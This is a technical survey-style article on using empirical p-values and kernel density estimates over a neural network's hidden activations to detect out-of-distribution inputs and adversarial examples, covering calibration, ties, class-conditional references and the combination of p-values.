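# Empirical p-values and kernel density estimation for detecting anomalous activations in deep networks

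## Hidden activations, reference sets and the two tests

Empirical p-values and kernel density estimation (KDE) are two statistical methods for judging whether a new observation fits with earlier ones. In deep learning, researchers use them to detect inputs that a neural network is unlikely to handle correctly. Both methods work on the numbers that the network computes internally. An operator records those numbers for hundreds or thousands of ordinary inputs, then compares each new input's numbers with the record. An empirical p-value is roughly the share of recorded values at least as extreme as the new one. A kernel density estimate measures how densely the recorded values lie around the new one. Neither method changes the network, and their basic versions need no examples of anomalies.

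### Units, layers and activations

A deep network is a chain of layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixel values of an image. Each later layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. The most common such function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The last layer gives the output, and the layers between the first and last are called hidden layers. In a classifier, the output is one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The largest probability is the network's confidence.

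A hidden layer consists of units, and a unit's activation is the value it takes on a given input. In the simplest layers, a unit is a single neuron. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply each small filter at every position of the image, producing a grid of numbers called a channel. *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues, 2020) averages each grid, as is usual, so that a channel also counts as one unit with one activation. A layer's activations together form a vector. In a ResNet-18, a common image classifier used in some of the experiments in *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), the last hidden layer yields a vector of 512 numbers.

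Hidden activations are worth examining because the confidence a network reports is often high when it should be low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, mention a photograph of a crab that a model confidently put in the class "clapping". *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) argues that a ReLU network is almost always highly confident about inputs far enough from its training data.

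Hidden layers can contain evidence of an anomaly that is missing from the output. The ResNet-18, for example, has 512 activations in its last hidden layer and ten classes. Each logit is a weighted sum of those activations plus a constant, so the activation vector can move any distance in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. An odd input may therefore push the activations far from anything seen in training and still produce an ordinary, confident output. Wang and colleagues checked this on a large image classifier by measuring the angle between the activation vector and the part of the space that the logits depend on. That angle alone separated pictures of textures from ordinary images better than scores computed from the output did. It did worse on photographs of plants and animals. They attributed this to the fact that the angle doesn't take into account which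 class an input resembles.

The difference also appears in single units. Sun and colleagues compared average activations in the last hidden layer of a larger network, a ResNet-50. On ordinary images, the averages were nearly the same from unit to unit. On images from an unfamiliar source, they varied widely, and a few units had very high values, which fed into the output and inflated the confidence. Earlier layers showed much less of this, probably because they respond to edges and simple textures that familiar and unfamiliar images share. So an unusual input may leave unusual activations in some units of some layers. Detectors that rank units one at a time depend on this. In *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, Akinwande, Cintas and colleagues (2020) state as their key assumption that when an anomaly is present, at least some group of activations will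 look systematically extreme.

### Two kinds of unusual input

The survey *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) divides anomalies into unintentional and intentional ones. The main unintentional kind is the out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which comes from a source unlike the one the network was trained on. Experimenters usually simulate OOD inputs with a second dataset whose categories do not overlap with those of the training data, such as photographs of house numbers for a network that classifies animals and vehicles.

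The intentional kind is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it, although it still looks the same to a person. Experiments on adversarial examples mostly use a few standard families of altered images, each named after the method that produces it. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used the sets below. They altered only images that their classifier had got right, so its accuracy on each set was 100% before the change. The figures are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

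| Test set | Full name | Accuracy after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fast Gradient Sign Method | 7.03% |
| BIM-A | Basic Iterative Method, images close to the class boundary | 0.57% |
| BIM-B | Basic Iterative Method, images well past the boundary | 0.57% |
| JSMA | Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack | 0.20% |
| C&W | Carlini–Wagner | 0.89% |

### From activations to a decision

Detectors built on hidden activations differ a great deal in detail but share a basic structure, which Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) wrote down as a general algorithm in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*.

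Detection begins with a reference set, which is a collection of ordinary inputs that the operator runs through the trained network while recording the activations. Some researchers call this set the "background". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a different method to look for abnormal internal processing, but its "trusted set" plays the same role. The reference set defines what counts as normal, so any anomalies in it also count as normal. Raghuram and colleagues use inputs that played no part in training the network, while Feinman and colleagues use the training data.

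When a new input arrives, the detector compares its activations with the recorded ones. It may compare them unit by unit, layer by layer or as one whole vector. This often produces many numbers, which the detector must reduce to a single anomaly score that is higher for more unusual inputs. Numbers from different layers can have very different scales, so Raghuram and colleagues first convert them to p-values, which for ordinary inputs are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scale.

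*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) stores only two numbers per unit, for instance the 1st and 99th percentiles of its activations on ordinary data. The anomaly score of a new input is the number of units whose activation falls outside their stored range. This amounts to ranking the new activation among each unit's ordinary activations and recording only whether it falls in either tail.

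The last step is to set the threshold above which the detector reports an anomaly. Operators normally set it from ordinary inputs alone, by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. If that rate is 1% and there are 1,000 ordinary inputs, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies the same rule to distances between activation vectors. It sorts the distances from each reference vector to its k-th nearest neighbour and sets the threshold at the chosen rank. This method and the algorithm of Raghuram and colleagues both use the reference inputs to set the threshold. A separate calibration set, which neither the network nor the detector has used before, is safer. When the detector compares a reference input with the full reference set, it matches the input with itself, and unless the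 software excludes that match, the input scores as slightly too ordinary. With either set, the threshold fixes only the rate of false alarms, and the number of missed anomalies depends on the anomalies themselves.

### A rank and a density can disagree

Suppose that a unit's activations on 100 reference inputs form two clusters, with fifty spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and the other fifty between 8.5 and 9.5. A unit that responds strongly to some classes and weakly to the rest could easily behave like this. Now suppose that a new input produces an activation of 5, midway between the clusters.

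Counting from the top, the p-value depends on how many reference values are at least as large as 5. Fifty are, so the p-value is about one half, which gives no sign of an anomaly. Counting from the bottom gives the same result. KDE estimates a density, a curve that is high where values are common and low where they are rare, by placing a small bump on every reference value and averaging the bumps. With bumps about 0.3 wide, the curve is almost zero at 5, so KDE marks the new value as highly anomalous.

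The two tests also disagree at the edge of a hump. Only three reference values are as large as 9.45, so its p-value is about 0.04, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. But other reference values lie close to it, and the density there is still more than half of what it is in the middle of the hump. Judged by rank, 9.45 is therefore more suspicious than 5, and density reverses that order.

Both answers are valid, because a tail rank measures extremeness and a density measures isolation. The two agree on a value such as 20, which is far above everything in the reference set. Unlike the rank, the density depends on the width of the bumps, or bandwidth. With bumps 5 wide, the two humps merge into one broad hump that peaks at 5, where the gap was. If the two humps belong to different classes, the rank can handle the gap with a class-conditional comparison, which uses only reference inputs of the class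 that the network predicts. This leaves a single hump, and 5 lies outside it.

### Measuring a detector

Most studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of positives the detector correctly flags against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, across all thresholds. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give ordinary inputs higher anomaly scores than anomalies. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the AUROC is the same whichever group is labelled positive.

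The choice of positive class strongly affects the other common measure, the false positive rate (FPR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR). *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ordinary images as the positive class. The threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images, and the FPR is the share of out-of-distribution images that are also accepted. If anomalies are the positive class, as they are for Feinman and colleagues, the FPR is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalies. The two figures can differ widely for the same detector, so a reported FPR is hard to interpret without knowing the positive class.

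A score can also have a good AUROC but a poor FPR. Sun and colleagues computed a score from the output of their ResNet-50 and tested it on unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals, with ordinary images as the positive class. The AUROC was 0.90, but 56% of these photographs passed as ordinary at the 95% threshold. After they capped unusually large activations in the last hidden layer, the AUROC rose to 0.96 and the share that passed fell to 20%.

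Neither measure accounts for how rare anomalies are. If one input in a thousand is anomalous and the detector flags 5% of ordinary inputs, it raises about fifty false alarms for each anomaly, even if it never misses one.

### How the two tests came to deep networks

Density estimation was the earlier of the two tests. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop named novel input data as an important source of error in industrial networks, proposed a numerical measure of novelty, and tried it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Erdil and colleagues count this as the first use of KDE for this purpose. Bishop applied the measure to the network's inputs, not its hidden units. There were only twelve inputs, whereas an image has thousands of pixels, far too many for the same approach.

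In 2017, Feinman and colleagues moved the density estimate to the last hidden layer to detect adversarial examples. They reasoned that natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images, that an altered image usually falls outside this region, and that the region has a simpler shape in the network's deeper layers. They expected the estimate to be less reliable when an altered image lands very near the region of the wrong class, because it has many neighbours there. For such cases they added a second measure, based on how much the network's output varies when units are switched off at random.

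A year later, *Subset Scanning over Neural Network Activations* (Speakman, Sridharan and colleagues, 2018) gave each unit a rank-based p-value and searched for the group of units whose p-values were jointly most surprising. *Deep Mining* (Speakman, Cintas and colleagues, 2020) extended the search to groups of inputs that are "weird together". Akinwande and colleagues applied the method to speech recognition, and *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models.

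By 2023 both tests were established enough to serve as baselines, simple methods that a new one must beat to justify its extra trouble. In *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Akumu, Cintas and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing the stored activations of each unit with a small histogram, and compared this with empirical p-values and KDE. Unlike Feinman's KDE, theirs is fitted to one unit at a time and uses the area under the curve above the new value. This turns the density back into a tail rank, so the value 5 in the example above would look ordinary under both baselines. They compared the histogram method's memory use and speed with both baselines, but its detection accuracy only with empirical p-values.

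## Empirical p-values: ranking a value against a reference set

Suppose that a unit produced the activations 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4 on nine ordinary inputs, which form the reference set. A new input then produces an activation of 1.8. Its empirical p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference values at least as large as the new one) / (N + 1)

where N is the size of the reference set. Only one reference value, 2.4, is at least as large as 1.8, so p = 2/10 = 0.2. An activation of 3.0 is larger than all nine and gets p = 1/10 = 0.1. Small p-values mark unusual activations. A detector that needs a score which rises with strangeness can use 1 − p or the negative logarithm of p.

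Without the added 1s, 3.0 would get p = 0, implying that no ordinary input could ever produce it, which nine values cannot show. If the new input is ordinary, its activation is one of ten ordinary values, each equally likely to be the largest. One ordinary input in ten would therefore get p = 0, and a detector that flags p-values up to 0.05 would raise twice as many false alarms as intended. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake throughout genomics, where researchers get their reference values by randomly reshuffling the data. With m reshufflings, the published p-values were often too small by about 1/m. The underlying reason, according to *permApprox* (2026), is that the observed value is itself a member of the reference distribution.

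The formula gives an upper-tail p-value, which detects units that respond too strongly. Counting the reference values at or below the new one instead gives a lower-tail p-value, which detects units that respond too weakly. A two-sided p-value is twice the smaller of the two, capped at 1, because testing both tails gives two chances of a false alarm.

| New activation | Upper-tail p | Lower-tail p | Two-sided p |
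|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Akumu and colleagues use the upper tail. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, use both tails for the channels of an image network, since an anomaly can make a channel's value unusually high or low. Their printed algorithm computes the upper-tail p-value by subtracting the lower-tail p-value from one. This drops the one that is normally added to the count, so an activation above the whole reference set gets a p-value of exactly zero. Counting the upper tail directly avoids this problem.

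The lower tail is of little use for a ReLU unit that often outputs zero. In the example, a third of the reference values are zero and no activation can be lower, so the smallest possible lower-tail p-value is 0.4. The test will therefore miss an input that should activate the unit but doesn't.

### Why the p-value is valid

A p-value is valid if, for every α between 0 and 1, the probability that an ordinary input gets a p-value of α or less is at most α. An operator who flags every input with p ≤ 0.05 will then wrongly flag at most 5% of ordinary inputs on average. Validity requires only that the new value and the reference values be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

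*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) gives a short proof that, for exchangeable values, the chance of a p-value of α or less is at most α. When the new value and the N reference values are ranked together from the largest down, the p-value is the new value's rank divided by N + 1. The 1 in the formula's numerator counts the new value itself. If the values are exchangeable and all different, the new value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1. The p-value is α or less when the rank is at most α(N + 1). The chance of this is the number of whole ranks up to α(N + 1), divided by N + 1, which cannot be more than α. With nine reference values and α = 0.25, ranks 1 and 2 qualify, so the chance is 0.2. The guarantee still holds when there are ties, because the formula ranks the new value last among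 the values it ties with, which can only raise its p-value.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so the activations can be skewed, form two clusters or pile up at zero. It also holds when the reference set is small. Ranking is attractive for hidden units mainly because their activations rarely follow a standard distribution.

The proof also gives a way to check exchangeability. On fresh ordinary inputs, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, apart from the effects of ties and the limited number of values p can take. If they cluster near zero, exchangeability has failed and the detector will raise more false alarms than the operator asked for.

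A unit that produced random noise would give valid p-values but would not help detect anomalies. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without knowing something about the anomalies in advance.

### When the reference set does not match

The most common way to lose exchangeability is to use the network's training data as the reference set. Training adjusts the network to those inputs, so their activations can differ systematically from those of new inputs from the same source. An ordinary new input may then look unusual just because the network was not trained on it.

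Haroush and colleagues rank the individual channels against training images, which are more numerous, but rank the detector's final score against held-out images, which is enough to make the resulting p-value valid. They checked this on two image collections, with 800 held-out images per class for the ranking and another 200 per class for testing, and the p-values were evenly spread. When they used training images for the final ranking too, the p-values of one of their networks were too small over part of the range. Using held-out images barely reduced detection. At a 5% false alarm rate, both versions caught about 98% of the out-of-distribution images on average, over the same twelve combinations of network, training data and anomaly.

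Akumu and colleagues take all their reference activations from the training data, so their p-values don't guarantee a false alarm rate. This matters less for comparing detectors than for setting a threshold.

Drift has a similar effect. As a camera ages, the seasons change or a website attracts different users, ordinary inputs slowly move away from the reference set. If a unit's ordinary activations follow a bell curve and move up by only half a standard deviation, about 13% of ordinary inputs will get an upper-tail p-value below 0.05, and more than 3% will get one below 0.01. Downward drift hides anomalies. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a further difficulty with data collected over time. Successive measurements often depend on one another, so their order carries information and they aren't exchangeable even when nothing has drifted.

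An example from particle physics shows how large the error can become. Araz and Spannowsky scored particle collisions with a trained classifier and took the reference scores from collisions outside the mass range they were searching. Because the classifier's score varied with mass, ordinary collisions inside the range got p-values that were too small. Together, these p-values produced a false signal of about 46 standard deviations, when physicists normally require five before claiming a discovery. The false signal disappeared when Araz and Spannowsky reweighted the reference scores to correct for the mismatch.

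Anomalies in the reference set cause the opposite problem. If 1% of the reference inputs are anomalies with very high activations, a new anomaly of the same kind will rank among them and may get a p-value close to 0.01 instead of something much smaller. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by discarding the highest 2% of the reference scores. This weakens the guarantee, because the bound on the false alarm rate rises from α to α plus the share discarded plus the share of anomalies. If 2% of the reference inputs were anomalous, a nominal 1% false alarm rate can be as high as 5%.

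### References for each class

Changes in the mix of classes also break exchangeability. Suppose a unit responds strongly only to cats, and cats make up 5% of the reference set. They fill the top 5% of the ranking, so nearly every new cat gets a p-value of about 0.05 or less. As long as cats remain 5% of the incoming images, a threshold of 0.05 gives the intended 5% false alarm rate, but all the false alarms are cats. If the share of cats rises to 30%, so does the false alarm rate.

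The usual remedy is a class-conditional reference set, and the same idea, known as Mondrian conformal prediction, works for any grouping fixed in advance. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) applies it to a detector that measures particle energy, ranking each new particle's signal only against calibration signals of similar energy. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below α within every energy band, whereas a single ranking would control only the overall rate.

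Class-conditional references can also reveal anomalies that a pooled reference hides. If a unit is inactive on most images but always active on images of dogs, its inactivity on a dog image looks ordinary in the pooled ranking even though it is very unusual for that class. The same applies to a value in the gap between the two clusters in the earlier example.

Haroush and colleagues group their reference images by true class, but for a new image they can only use the predicted class, which may be wrong. A misclassified image is compared with the wrong group, and in the worst case it always raises an alarm. They show that the false alarm rate is at most α times the network's accuracy, plus its error rate. For a network that is 95% accurate and α = 0.01, this bound is almost 6%, of which 5 percentage points come from misclassification. Many operators would be glad to have misclassified images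 flagged, but a p-value threshold of α no longer guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α.

Raghuram and colleagues form the reference group for the predicted class from inputs that the network assigned to that class, rightly or wrongly. The same grouping rule then applies to old and new inputs, so exchangeability holds within each group and the extra term disappears. However, the reference group for dogs then contains some foxes that the network mistook for dogs, so another such fox is less likely to stand out.

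A more cautious option, which Haroush and colleagues also prove valid, is to compute a p-value for every class and keep the largest. The detector raises an alarm only if the input looks unusual for every class. This suits out-of-distribution inputs but not adversarial examples, which often still resemble their original class. Raghuram and colleagues use that resemblance in their score for adversarial examples, which compares the highest p-value among the other classes with the p-value for the predicted class. The score is high when an input is atypical of the predicted class and typical of another.

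All of these methods divide the reference data into smaller groups. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has only 100 held-out images per class, so no class-conditional p-value based on them can be smaller than 1/101, or about 0.01. Haroush and colleagues left CIFAR-100 out of their check on held-out data because it had too few images.

### The smallest possible p-value

With N reference values, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), because the count in the numerator is always at least one. Reaching p ≤ 0.001 therefore requires at least 999 reference values. If each of 1,000 classes has its own reference set, the total is at least 999,000 inputs. A detector that tests many units at once and divides the permitted error rate among them needs larger reference sets. Dividing 0.05 among 1,000 units leaves 0.00005 for each, so no unit can be flagged, however extreme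 its activation, unless it has at least 19,999 reference values.

The limit also means that anomalies of very different sizes can get the same p-value. In the example, activations of 3.0 and 300 both get p = 0.1, because the p-value depends only on rank and both are above the largest reference value.

There are several ways around this, each with drawbacks. Raghuram and colleagues average their p-values over 100 random resamples of the reference data, which makes the estimates steadier but adds no information about values above the largest one recorded. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe methods that divide the ordinary data into parts, fit the detector repeatedly with one part left out each time, and score the part left out. This allows every input to be used for both fitting and ranking, but it requires more computation and gives a weaker or only approximate guarantee.

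Another approach is to fit a smooth curve to the reference values and use the area in its tail as the p-value. *permApprox* recommends a fitted tail when researchers need very small p-values from a limited number of reshufflings. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software package includes a version that uses a kernel density estimate and can return arbitrarily small p-values, but they warn that it no longer guarantees the false alarm rate. The added precision comes from an assumption about how the tail continues beyond the observed data.

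### Ties and p-value ranges

ReLU units produce many ties because they turn every negative sum into exactly zero. In the example, a new activation of 0 ties with three reference values and is smaller than the other six. The formula counts all nine as at least as large and gives p = 10/10 = 1.0. This p-value is valid, but it treats the new zero as if it ranked below the three reference zeros, even though all four are equal.

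McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013), in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*, replaced the single p-value with a range. They were looking for suspicious groups of records in customs, hospital and computer network data, where many records have identical values. For the upper tail of an activation, their range runs

from (number of larger reference values) / (N + 1)

to (number of larger reference values + number of ties + 1) / (N + 1).

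For a new activation of 0, six reference values are larger and three are equal, so its p-value range is 0.6 to 1.0. An activation of 1.8 has no ties, and its range is 0.1 to 0.2. The upper end of the range is always the ordinary p-value.

A number drawn at random from the range behaves like a p-value without ties. Suppose we know the ten activations, including the four zeros, but not which one is new. The new one has a 4/10 chance of being a zero, and the range for a zero is also 0.4 wide. The chance of every other value also equals the width of its range, so across ordinary inputs the random draws spread evenly between 0 and 1. McFowland and colleagues state this for large reference sets, but it is true for any size if the new and reference activations are exchangeable.

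Ranges make little difference when a detector examines one unit, since an activation of zero is never suspicious in the upper tail. They matter when it counts how many units look unusual. Suppose that 400 of a layer's 1,000 units are silent on every ordinary input and also on the new one. On an ordinary input, about 5% of all p-values, or 50, should fall below 0.05. But without ranges, the silent units all get p = 1.0, so only the other 600 can contribute, and the count is about 30. A mild anomaly that raised the count to 50 would look normal because it would match the expected count.

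With ranges, each unit counts as the share of its range that lies below the cut-off. A unit that is always silent has a range of 0 to 1, so it counts as 0.05 of a significant unit. The 400 silent units together add 20, so the expected total is again 50.

Akumu and colleagues adopt these ranges for network activations and treat values in the same histogram bin as ties. They describe the p-value as the proportion of reference activations at least as large as the new one, but their printed equations don't match this description. Both equations subtract the counts in the upper bins from the total number of reference values, which leaves the number of values at the lower end. If each distinct value in the example has its own bin, the equations give a new activation of 0 a minimum p-value of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.1. An activation of 2.4, equal to the highest in the reference set, gets 0.9 for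 both.

The definition in words gives a simpler range. The lower end is the number of values in higher bins, divided by N + 1. The upper end is the number of values in the same or higher bins, plus one, all divided by N + 1. The range is therefore 0.6 to 1.0 for an activation of 0, and 0 to 0.2 for an activation of 2.4, which agrees with McFowland and colleagues. The mistake is probably only in the printed equations, because the histogram p-values in the experiments of Akumu and colleagues were distributed much like ordinary empirical ones.

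### Calibrating any detector's score

The rank formula works for any number, so it can also be applied to a detector's final anomaly score. The operator runs the finished detector on a calibration set of ordinary inputs, records the scores, and ranks each new input's score among them. The result is a conformal p-value. The same proof holds, provided the operator fixes the detector before looking at the calibration set. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that any detector can be used. A poor one still gives valid p-values but catches few anomalies.

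This lets the operator rank inputs by their kernel density estimates, which turns a density into a false alarm rate. For example, only the density estimate marked the earlier activation of 5, in the gap between two clusters, as anomalous. If the operator counts the lowest density as most anomalous and uses 99 calibration inputs that all lie within the clusters, the new input has the lowest density of all and gets p = 1/100 = 0.01.

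Ranking at the end also corrects for any choices made earlier in the scoring. In *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow*, the detector examines many regions of each signal and keeps the most anomalous. Searching many regions makes high scores more common, but the ranking accounts for this because the calibration signals go through the same search. The same applies to a detector that combines thousands of units. It needs only enough calibration inputs for one final p-value, whereas testing 1,000 units separately would require the 19,999 mentioned above.

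The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines the false alarm rate for an operator who has only one. Suppose there are 99 calibration inputs and the operator flags p ≤ 0.01. The detector then flags any input that scores above the highest calibration score. If that score is low, false alarms will be more frequent for as long as the operator uses this calibration set. The true rate exceeds 2%, double the intended rate, if all 99 calibration scores fall below the level that 2% of ordinary inputs exceed. The chance of that is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%.

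If the scores have no ties, the actual false alarm rate follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ. Here n is the number of calibration inputs and ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. The distribution's spread relative to α is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where nα is the number of calibration scores expected beyond the threshold, so low false alarm rates are the hardest to set precisely. Bates and colleagues find that with 1,600 calibration inputs, the actual rate is very unlikely to exceed 12% when the nominal rate is 10%, but could quite possibly exceed 1.5% when the nominal rate is 1%.

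An operator who wants a guarantee for their particular calibration set can use a stricter threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the Beta distribution to find one that keeps the false alarm rate below a target with a chosen level of confidence. With 999 calibration inputs, a target of 5% and 90% confidence, the threshold is about 0.041 instead of 0.05. Bates and colleagues instead adjust the p-values, so that with 90% confidence they are valid at all thresholds at once. This correction is larger. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046 in one version of the adjustment, and a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038.

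### A p-value for nearest neighbours without ranking

Niihori, Nishino and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) take a different approach in *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference*. Their detector measures the distance from a new input's activation vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference vectors. They model each input as an unknown signal plus normally distributed noise, and test whether the new input and a representative neighbour have the same underlying signal.

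The detector picks the neighbour using the same data as the test, so a naive test that treats the neighbour as fixed in advance gives the wrong p-value. Niihori and colleagues correct for this with selective inference, which computes the probability only over outcomes in which the detector would have picked the same neighbour.

The method was tested on small patches of photographs of industrial products, with 100 normal patches as the reference set for each position. On a normal patch of a capsule, the naive p-value was 0.045, a false alarm at the 5% level, while the corrected p-value was 0.394. On a defective patch, the corrected p-value was 0.011. Across ten kinds of product, the corrected test kept false alarms below 5% and caught more defects than the other methods compared. The comparison did not include a conformal p-value.

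With 100 reference patches, ranking could never give a p-value below about 0.01, whereas some of the corrected p-values were zero to four decimal places. This precision depends on the assumption that the noise follows a bell curve. Niihori and colleagues found that small departures from that assumption did little damage, but the guarantee no longer strictly applies. The test is also narrower than ranking, because it checks only whether images differ by more than noise. Photographs of the same part from the same angle may well differ only by noise, but two ordinary photographs of dogs differ by far more, so the test could flag one of them as anomalous. The method doesn't currently cover transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

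### Many inputs and rare anomalies

Even with a valid p-value, most alarms can be false if anomalies are rare, because the p-value limits only the share of ordinary inputs that raise an alarm. Suppose one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector has a false alarm rate of 1% and catches 90% of anomalies. Out of 10,000 inputs, it raises on average about 100 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

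A p-value of 0.01 therefore doesn't mean that the alarm has a 1% chance of being false. Niihori and colleagues describe their p-values this way, but their theorem covers only how often the test flags an input when there is no real difference. If detection stayed at 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms in the example to be real. A p-value that small requires about 11,000 calibration inputs.

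The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works on a batch of inputs. The procedure sorts the batch's m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with q/m, the second smallest with 2q/m, and so on, where q is the target rate. It then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and flags that input and all those before it. Because the limit rises with rank, the cutoff can be more lenient when the batch contains more small p-values.

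Araz and Spannowsky illustrate this with 200 simulated cases, ten of which contain a moderate signal. A fixed p-value cut-off of 0.05 would flag about ten of the others by chance. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flagged all ten real signals and two false ones. About 17% of the flags in this batch were therefore false, but the average over 2,000 repetitions stayed within the target.

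The procedure needs very small p-values when anomalies are rare. With q = 0.1, it flags a single anomaly among 10,000 inputs only if the anomaly's p-value is 0.00001 or less, which requires at least 99,999 calibration inputs. If the batch contains ten equally extreme anomalies, the threshold rises to 0.0001, and 9,999 calibration inputs are enough.

All the p-values in a batch come from the same calibration set, so if its scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average, because this kind of dependence pushes all the p-values in the same direction. Other methods are less robust. Fisher's method tests whether a batch contains any anomalies by adding up the logarithms of the p-values. With a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, the actual false alarm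 rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, it is about 72% or higher.

Even Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate only on average over calibration sets, so some operators get a higher rate than others. Bates and colleagues measured this on standard datasets with an isolation forest, a common anomaly detector that scores inputs by how easily random splits separate them from the rest. One input in ten was anomalous, and the target false discovery rate was 20%. They used a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that estimates how many inputs are ordinary. The table compares the usual conformal p-values with those adjusted to hold for the particular calibration set used. The "unlucky" columns give the false discovery rate that one calibration set in ten exceeded.

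| Dataset | Unlucky rate, usual | Unlucky rate, adjusted | Anomalies caught, usual | Anomalies caught, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |

The stronger guarantee loses almost no detections when anomalies are easy to spot, as in the shuttle data, but it loses more than three quarters of them on the handwritten digits. In simulations, the usual p-values also controlled the rate for individual operators, but only when the calibration set was very large.

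## Combining p-values from many units and layers by a formula

A layer with 1,000 units produces 1,000 p-values for every input. On an ordinary input, about 50 of them fall below 0.05 by chance, and if the units are independent, the smallest is typically around 0.001. A detector that raised an alarm whenever any unit had p ≤ 0.05 would therefore flag nearly every input. This is the multiple-testing problem. Subset scanning deals with it by searching for the most surprising group of units. A simpler approach is to combine all the p-values into one number with a fixed formula.

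### Four formulas

Let m be the number of p-values, sorted from the smallest, p₁, to the largest, pₘ. The formulas in common use are:

- **Bonferroni:** m × p₁, capped at 1.
- **Simes:** the smallest of the values m × pᵢ / i, where i runs from 1 to m.
- **Fisher:** −2 Σ ln p, the sum of the logarithms of all the p-values, multiplied by −2.
- **Harmonic mean:** m / Σ(1/p).

The Bonferroni and Simes formulas return a p-value directly. Fisher's statistic grows as the p-values shrink. If the m p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is the area under that distribution above the observed statistic. The harmonic mean is only roughly a p-value, and to be valid under every kind of dependence it needs a multiplier that grows slowly with m.

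The table applies the formulas to 100 units in three situations. In the first, one unit has p = 0.0001 and the other 99 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.75, so each is a quarter smaller than usual. In the third, every unit has p = 0.3. The harmonic means are shown without a multiplier.

| Formula | One extreme unit | All units slightly unusual | All units at 0.3 |
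|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Simes | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| Fisher | 0.21 | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.3 |

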